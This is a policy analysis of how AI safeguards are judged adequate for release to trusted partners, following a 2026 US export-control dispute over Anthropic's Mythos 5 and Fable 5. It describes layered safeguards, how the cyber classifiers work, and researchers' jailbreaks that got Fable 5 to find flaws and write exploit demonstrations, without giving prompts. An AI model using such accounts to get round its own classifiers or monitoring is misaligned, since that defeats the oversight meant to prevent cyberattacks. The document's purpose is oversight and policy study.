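# Judging whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough for release to trusted partners: the criteria and who decides

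## What is being judged, and what "adequate" could mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. During 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, held some of their frontier models back from general release, which means sale to any customer, and gave them to trusted partners instead. A trusted partner is an organisation that gets to use a model before, or instead of, the general public. Many of these partners are technology companies, security firms and banks whose software many other people depend on.

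A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is as useful to people who want to break in through them as to the people who must fix them, which is why its release is restricted and why trusted partners are given an exception. Before the partners get the model, someone has to decide that the safeguards, meaning everything that stands in the way of misuse, are good enough for them. When an official makes that decision formally, it is called a determination, which is a finding that the case meets a standard. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary made one for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 but published no test for it. Who should make such decisions, and by what standard, is still in dispute.

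### One model, two products

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. They share the same weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what a model can do, and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5. Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software, access to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners, and by June Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

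One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, illustrates what the company was holding back. Testers gave Mythos 5 a set of crashes from Firefox 147, with some of the browser's outer defences removed, and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. It succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable model that Anthropic sold to everyone.

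The argument for Fable 5 is that most customers never make such requests. When its safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers, Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

The case for Mythos 5 is that these blocks stop professionals from doing legitimate work. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and the testers routinely write exploits. Anthropic observed in July that this work differs from a crime in who does it and under what authority. Software that screens text cannot check a claim of authority, so a partner becomes "trusted" through a separate process that can.

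OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has kept the split through two further generations. Its support page *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 as generally available and Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners, both from 9 November 2026.

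### The layers of safeguards

No single safeguard stops all misuse, so developers layer several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the security term for this, "defense in depth".

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It is built into the weights, so Mythos 5 has it as much as Fable 5 does. Anthropic tested it by sending Mythos 5 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages with no other safeguard running, and 97.09% of the responses were harmless. That is a respectable rate for single requests, but it is little evidence of how the model handles dual-use security work, because the same model wrote Firefox exploits in nearly nine out of ten trials.

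Classifiers do most of the blocking in that area. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Anything suspicious then goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic set the system to err on the side of blocking, so it also stops many harmless requests. On one exploit-writing benchmark it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model had already done some of the work. Users can also try to defeat classifiers with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole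 class of harmful behaviour rather than one narrow task. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

Identity checks and access limits apply to the person rather than the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three-tier scheme through which security professionals have applied for Mythos models since October 2026. Individuals must show a government photo ID and qualify only for the lowest tier. An organisation that wants the middle tier, for authorised break-in testing, must show evidence of its security work and attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing. It may then name up to 75 users. The top tier, for testing systems such as power grids, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing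 members move into this tier without a fresh review for current models. An earlier October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* also lists grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules, such as the seat limits, but much of the scheme relies on the applicant's word, including the attestation about background checks.

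Access limits can also restrict a model's outputs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), Anthropic announced a scanning product in which Mythos 5 reads a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot prompt the model. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour comes from people with direct access, who can try to steer the model towards harm.

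Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that a check on one conversation would miss. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works, and the pattern shows only when the requests are examined together. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic therefore began in June to keep all prompts and answers on these models for 30 days. Automated systems scan them, and approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled and logged process, for example after it has been flagged.

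This layer has since become weaker. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, hospitals and law firms could not reconcile the rule with their privacy obligations. The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends any flags to the customer's staff. This should work well against a thief using stolen credentials, but it looks much weaker against misuse by the partner's own staff. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may have no data retained, and Anthropic lets organisations with that exemption use the verification scheme for internal work. Some trusted partners can therefore have relaxed classifiers and no stored record at the same time.

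Every safeguard outside the weights works only if users reach the model through servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without classifiers, identity checks or monitoring. Anthropic wrote that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Approving or refusing a particular partner hardly changes the risk of theft, since partners query the model and do not have a copy of it.

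The table shows what is left when a partner gets the model with its cyber classifiers relaxed, under the October 2026 rules.

| Layer | Fable, any customer | Mythos, trusted partner |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In place | In place |
| Cyber classifiers | Block offensive and much dual-use work | Relaxed according to tier |
| Biology and chemistry classifiers | In place | In place |
| Identity checks and access limits | Ordinary account | Verification and security controls; user caps in the upper tiers |
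| Monitoring | 30-day retention, with exemptions | 30-day retention, with exemptions |
| Security of the weights | In place | In place |

Release to trusted partners removes only one layer of safeguards, but that layer kept the user from getting a working exploit. In exchange, the developer knows much more about who the user is.

### Four meanings of "adequate"

People who call such an arrangement adequate may have any of four tests in mind, and they seldom say which.

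One meaning of "adequate" is that residual risk, the risk left over after all the safeguards, stays below a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator decided that no partner programme may carry more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of leading to a blackout. A programme above that limit would fail however useful it was. Real limits are rarely this precise. Anthropic's framework defines its cyber tiers by capability. The lower tier is for models that assist human attackers using known techniques, and the upper tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier. Where Anthropic describes risk, it uses words such as "low" and "very low" and gives no numbers.

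A different test measures capability gain, also called uplift, which is what the model, or a jailbreak of it, lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have helped an attacker a great deal, but the same behaviour today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. This test therefore gets easier to pass as rival models improve, even if the world is no safer.

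Others weigh the benefits to defenders against the risk. An electricity company might use the model to find and repair two hundred flaws in its control software, with a small chance that an employee leaks one working exploit. On this test, the company should have the model if the repairs prevent more harm than the leak would cause. The result depends heavily on how fast the company can make repairs, since finding a flaw doesn't help defenders until someone fixes it. Anthropic makes this type of argument for Glasswing, saying the programme gave defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became available to everyone, including malicious actors.

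Best available practice is the most modest standard. A developer meets it by doing what the most careful developers do. A partner programme that verified identities, required strong logins and kept logs would pass, provided nobody else was doing better. Comparisons between models can help show whether a developer meets this standard. One outside tester, for example, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had the most robust cyber safeguards of any model it had tried. But even the best available safeguards may be too weak for the risk.

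The same arrangement, such as giving Mythos 5 to a Glasswing member in June, can pass one of these tests and fail another. It fails if Mythos 5 is compared with Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, because the Firefox result is then a very large capability gain. Compared with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Glasswing members had used since April, the gain is much smaller, from 70.8% to 88.4% on the Firefox test and almost nothing on some others. The verdict therefore depends on what counts as "already available". Mythos 5 passes a fixed limit set at Anthropic's upper tier, but it would fail a limit that ruled out any model able to take over a small, poorly defended company network, because the UK government's testers saw it complete a simulated attack of that sort in six of ten attempts. The programme probably passes on best practice. It may well pass on benefits too, though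 that depends on the number of repairs, which nobody has yet counted.

Fable 5's cyber requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. This seems right as long as the classifiers work. But within a few hours, the same UK testers found a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, though they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. A fixed limit of "no known way past the classifiers" would have ruled out the release.

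Developers also mix the tests. In its assessment of novel biological weapons, Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk low, which is a claim about a level. It also says that it does not judge the risk of a state gaining access to the model to be higher than for other models on the market, which is a comparison. Both statements may be true, but a reader who accepts one as a reason for release need not accept the other.

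### Export-control terms and the bodies involved

The US government acted on Mythos 5 through export-control law, which was written for goods, software and technical know-how. An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item abroad or to a particular foreign recipient. Normally a company consults published rules to see whether it needs one. With an "is-informed" letter, the government instead tells one company directly that certain exports now require a licence. One legal ground for such a letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), is an unacceptable risk of diversion, meaning that a controlled item reaches a user or use it was not meant for, in this case foreign military intelligence.

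If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country, even though nothing has crossed a border. This helps explain how the June 2026 letters could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. It is contested whether letting someone query a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

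Six public bodies recur in the dispute. Some of their roles come from Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but it sets no standard for the safeguards that should apply to those partners' access.

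- The Department of Commerce runs the export controls at issue here, through its Bureau of Industry and Security.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
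- The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity policy, and the NSA's director must consult this official before designating a model.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body and has tested Fable 5's safeguards.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's AI testing body, and its staff ran the simulated network attacks and found the early jailbreaks described above.

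## How the US government judged Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made three decisions about Anthropic's new models in June 2026 and set them out in private letters to the company. Reporters saw copies and quoted the main wording, but most of the evidence behind the decisions is not public.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Goes to selected Glasswing partners | Goes on general sale |
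| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign user; Anthropic switches it off for everyone | Same |
| 26 June | No licence required for listed US organisations | Licence still required; stays off |
| 30 June | No licence required for anyone | No licence required; back on sale 1 July |

### 12 June: a licence for every foreign user

In the first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before it gave either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule would last "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Amodei had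 realised that the letter would take the models offline, and he rang Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The stated reason was a risk that the models could be diverted to military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick relied on the military-intelligence rule described earlier and on a second power, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

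Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named no military-intelligence use that the models made possible, and that he applied a provision about a defined set of countries to foreigners of every nationality. Including every nationality makes more sense if he was worried about a public model with a hole in its safeguards. Anthropic already barred customers in China, but a foreign agent can open an account from somewhere else under a false name, and a rule that covered only Chinese users would not stop that.

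The best-documented evidence officials had was a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell its models. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had first mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and that he told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Those companies' findings are not public, so the later rebuttals from Anthropic and outside experts address only Amazon's report.

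The extent of the government's own testing is less clear. A White House official said that the administration consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, so those tests could have come before or after the letter.

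Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest on-record account of the decision to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body. He also said that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. US government testers had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so CAISI already knew something about them. But only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, so any new testing in that time must have been brief.

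Officials also had an older worry about diversion. In the weeks before the launch, they learned that Anthropic had given access to a Mythos model to a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. The company named in news reports has denied any such ties. The White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic withdrew access without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). The security agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

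Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that such suspicions were part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Both statements could be true, in which case Amazon's report prompted a step that some officials already wanted, and Anthropic spent the first days answering only part of the government's case.

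### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government. The most detailed public descriptions of the report come from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a specialist in handling software flaws. Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request.

The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They found a way to make it identify some of these flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these "proofs of concept" were the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams also write such code to understand a flaw and check that a repair works.

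Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched Fable 5 on the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing specific to Mythos. It thought Amazon's requests were of a type that is probably harmless and that Fable 5's classifiers block only as a precaution.

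This is good evidence that attackers gained almost nothing from what Fable 5 did in the report, but weaker evidence about what the bypass could have done. The flaws were already public or the researchers had planted them, and Anthropic called the ones it saw minor and relatively simple. We can't infer from a weak model's success on easy flaws whether the bypass would have let Fable 5 find hard ones, or write working exploits like those Mythos 5 produced for Firefox. Administration officials believed that it went that far, and told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Running the bypass on hard targets could settle this, but neither side appears to have published such a test.

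The two sides also seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic looked at the output the bypass had produced and found that anyone could get the same from other models. Officials looked at the capabilities the safeguards were meant to restrict. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, even a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards is worse than a weaker model having no safeguards at all, which is defensible if small holes tend to lead to larger ones. Lutnick did not include this bar in his letter, as far as the press reports show, and the official did not define it.

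Moussouris went further than Anthropic, arguing in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the report did not describe a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and write a test to confirm the repair. In her view, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do this, with several manual steps of their own. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defence.

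Her review carries weight because she had read the report and has long experience of export controls on security tools. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her as reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but she has said the company is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. The administration reportedly objected that she was a "radical Democrat", which does not bear on the analysis.

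On 14 June a group of security executives and researchers sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They asked for an end to the controls and an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter, and about 100 people had signed it by the next day. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) quotes the letter's central claim that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good".

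The number of signatures is weaker evidence about the Amazon report than it might seem, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report when they signed. They could speak only about security work in general. Their claim also fits badly with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Opus 4.8 succeeded about a tenth as often as Mythos 5. It holds up much better for reviewing code, which Amazon's researchers had asked for.

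### Did Anthropic take the warning seriously?

Administration officials have said repeatedly that they acted because of how Anthropic responded. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor matter and refused to fix it.

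People close to Anthropic deny this. They say the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. They also say that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that the government had approved Fable 5's release, or at least had not objected when told of it in advance. An administration official replied that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had indeed said publicly at the launch that a jailbreak was possible.

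In both accounts, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not agree to withdraw the model that afternoon. According to Politico, he asked for more time and information. The accounts differ mainly on whether he also refused to repair the flaw, and no recording or note of the calls is public.

A person familiar with the government's thinking said that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, the flaw alone was not enough to trigger the order, and officials were judging the developer as well as the model. There is a case for judging both, because new jailbreaks will keep appearing and the safety of a model on sale depends partly on how quickly its developer fixes them. But a few tense phone calls are a poor way to judge how quickly a developer will do that. One source told Axios that, if the models could not be made impossible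 to jailbreak, the solution might come down to a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which is not a standard a developer could test its safeguards against.

### 26 June: "appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners

Two weeks of talks followed, and Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. The official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency decided the changes were not good enough, and that Anthropic then made more.

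On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had helped lead the talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, citing a copy of the letter, reported that the Commerce Department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

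In the passages reporters quoted, Lutnick did not name the safeguards, say what they were appropriate for or describe any test results. Wingrove and Metz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Readers cannot tell which of the four meanings of "adequate" Lutnick had in mind: low residual risk, little capability gain, a net benefit to defenders or best available practice.

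Lutnick lifted the licence requirement only for organisations named in Annex A and for their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, who had lost access to the company's models under the first letter. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in the month, so many of them still lacked it, as did some foreign partners. In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for both models, but the letter gave no further details.

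Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time", and to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". This is a real drawback for partners, because a bank that reorganised its repair work around Mythos 5 in July could have lost the model the next morning, and nothing in the reported text entitled it to notice or a reason. Fable 5 stayed off in practice, because the remaining requirements would stay in force "until further notice" (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026).

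### 30 June: the controls end

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. The word "now" implies that something had changed, but neither he nor his department explained what. He added that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme. According to Axios, the heads of various agencies had signed off on the changes one after another. The government therefore seems to have consulted more widely before lifting the controls than before imposing them.

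The only technical change Anthropic has described in any detail is a new classifier for Fable 5, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in "over 99%" of cases, a figure that does not cover other jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes the figure as "99.9%", which would mean letting through a tenth as many attempts as a 99% rate. That number does not appear in Anthropic's post, so "over 99%" is the more reliable figure.

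The classifier let Anthropic block the behaviour that Moussouris had thought nobody could meaningfully fix. But Anthropic warned that it would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which is the sort of damage she had predicted.

It is also doubtful how much safer the change made anyone. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's own tests. The repair therefore did little by the criterion of capability gain, because the model had added little capability beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered. It did help meet a stricter criterion, that no known technique may get past the safeguards of a Mythos-class model. Officials had reportedly first asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible, but they accepted a repair for the bypass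 they knew about.

Anthropic's post also gives the most favourable verdict on its safeguards, saying that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of what some CAISI staff think, and CAISI itself does not appear to have published an assessment. The only other account of CAISI's view comes from the unnamed official, who said it found the company's early changes not good enough.

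The two accounts need not conflict. CAISI's researchers may have thought Fable 5's safeguards were far better than any other model's but still not good enough for what they were guarding. They may also have changed their minds as Anthropic made further fixes, though this fits less well with praise for the old version. If the government's own testers did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, its decision on 12 June to order the model's withdrawal must have been based on something besides the general quality of the safeguards.

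Lutnick's official findings were much narrower. In the three letters, he found first that the models posed a risk of diversion, then that safeguards were appropriate for certain partners, and finally that the risk no longer required controls. As far as the press reports show, he never stated how hard Fable 5 was to jailbreak. Anthropic supplied both the public figure for the new classifier and the comparison with weaker models.

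In the last letter, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them run their own tests before a broad release. It also offered computing power for government research and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

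Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic can at least control the second condition, but its promise to "work diligently" on protocols that nobody has written yet is hard to check, and the reported text leaves it to the department to decide whether the company has kept it.

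### Why the model with fewer safeguards came back first

On 26 June Lutnick cleared the model that will write exploits for its users, but kept the model with classifiers against exploit-writing off the market for four more days. This order fits the test he named, because the risk of diversion depends on who holds the model as well as on what it will do. A comparison of the safeguards alone would have suggested the opposite order.

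If an American electricity company on the list uses Mythos 5, the government knows who it is and can remove it from the list. A jailbreak of the cyber safeguards hardly matters there, since the staff already have the abilities it would unlock. The model could reach a foreign intelligence service only if an employee passed on its output or someone stole a login.

Anyone can sign up for Fable 5, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. The main barrier between a foreign intelligence service and Mythos-level hacking ability was therefore the set of classifiers that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed, at least for simple tasks. A flaw in those classifiers greatly increases the risk of diversion for Fable 5 but barely changes it for Mythos 5.

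Some details of the letter support this reading. The list contained only US institutions, and the earlier dispute over a partner had been about a foreign company. Lutnick also let the listed organisations' foreign employees use the model, which suggests that he trusted the employers to control access and did not object to foreign users as such. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, so officials were relying on named recipients in more than one case.

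Lutnick did not give this explanation himself, and more ordinary ones are possible. Anthropic may have needed four more days to finish the new classifier. Security professionals had also been demanding that defenders get the models back, and giving about 100 American institutions access was an easy first concession.

The diversion test does less to explain why Lutnick also dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 30 June, including for foreign organisations that had never been on his list. The new classifier cannot be the reason, because Anthropic built it for Fable 5. If the list was what made Mythos 5 safe enough on 26 June, something else must have replaced it four days later, most likely Anthropic's promise to work with the government on releases. Anthropic did not act as though it could now choose its partners alone. On the day the controls ended, it wrote that it was still coordinating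 with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing members, at home and abroad.

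## The view that the executive should decide, case by case

Lutnick decided each question about Anthropic's models as it came up, using a broad legal power without a published rule. On one view, the US government should treat every frontier model this way, with executive branch officials examining the model, its safeguards and its proposed users, then using their judgement.

The administration acts on this view more readily than it argues for it. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House even denied overseeing AI models, saying "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The case for the view therefore has to come from what individual officials have said about particular models and decisions.

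### The case for executive judgement

Officials know things about the threat that developers do not. In a government exercise, Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive classified systems within hours, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Senator Mark Warner later told a hearing that the head of the National Security Agency had said the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner's account needs some caution, because he was repeating someone else's remark and breaking into a system goes well beyond finding a flaw in it. In either account, the government learned how exposed its own systems were, which Anthropic could not have learned from tests on Firefox.

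The Treasury has a similar advantage with banks. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed Mythos with the heads of systemically important banks and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reports that he later helped shape the June executive order. Vice President JD Vance warned technology executives that such models could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water treatment plants. A developer can measure how often its model writes a working exploit, but can't easily find out how many water plants run the vulnerable software or which foreign agencies are trying to obtain the model.

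The executive can also act within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told the House committee in July that an "is-informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The June letter came about a day after Amazon's warning. A regulator that first had to draft a rule and invite comments would have needed months.

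The power to restrict a model is the least disputed part of the case for letting the executive decide. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that objects to any president having "sole control" over the industry, still wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily. Anthropic wrote on the day it lost its models that government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments", according to S&P Global, though it wanted the process set out in a statute.

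Officials also argue that the government cannot take a company's word for the safety of its own product. Kessler told the committee that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". A senior official told Fox Business that the quarrel over the jailbreak had damaged trust in Anthropic, but the argument does not depend on who was right in that quarrel. Any developer has spent heavily on a model by the time it judges the safeguards, and loses money for every week it holds the model back. If the developer's judgement is wrong, the government has to deal with any attack that follows.

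Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in May that attention had centred on cyber risk because Mythos was strong in that area, but that later models might be good at tasks related to biological or nuclear threats (Milken Institute, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2026). He said the government would need its own capacity to test for all of these. This is a good argument for having government testers, but it leaves open how much discretion the officials who read their results should have.

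### Section 3 of the executive order, step by step

Executive Order 14409 comes closest to a written procedure for this view. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows 30 days.

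The process in section 3 begins with classified benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the benchmarking method. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The NSA's director then makes the designation, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this puts an intelligence agency in the lead, where one might have expected a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The firm also warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. The Commerce Department, which made all the June decisions about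 Anthropic, has only a consulting role here.

Next, the developer may let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days. In the text printed in the Federal Register, this period comes before release to "other trusted partners", so officials can examine a model before any bank or electricity company gets it. Press and legal summaries often describe it instead as 30 days before public release. The order's conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk protect the developer's model while officials have it, but do not apply to the partners who get it afterwards.

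The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select the partners, aiming to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order has no procedure for settling disagreements between them. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. These organisations badly need help with defence, but many have few security staff, so a strict standard for partners' own security could exclude the users the order is mainly meant to reach.

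Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The disclaimer covers only "this section", and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement under export-control law ten days later without contradicting the order. S&P Global reports that Kessler himself linked such powers to the order, telling the committee that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignored the order's pathway. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore has good reason to expect restrictions on its models.

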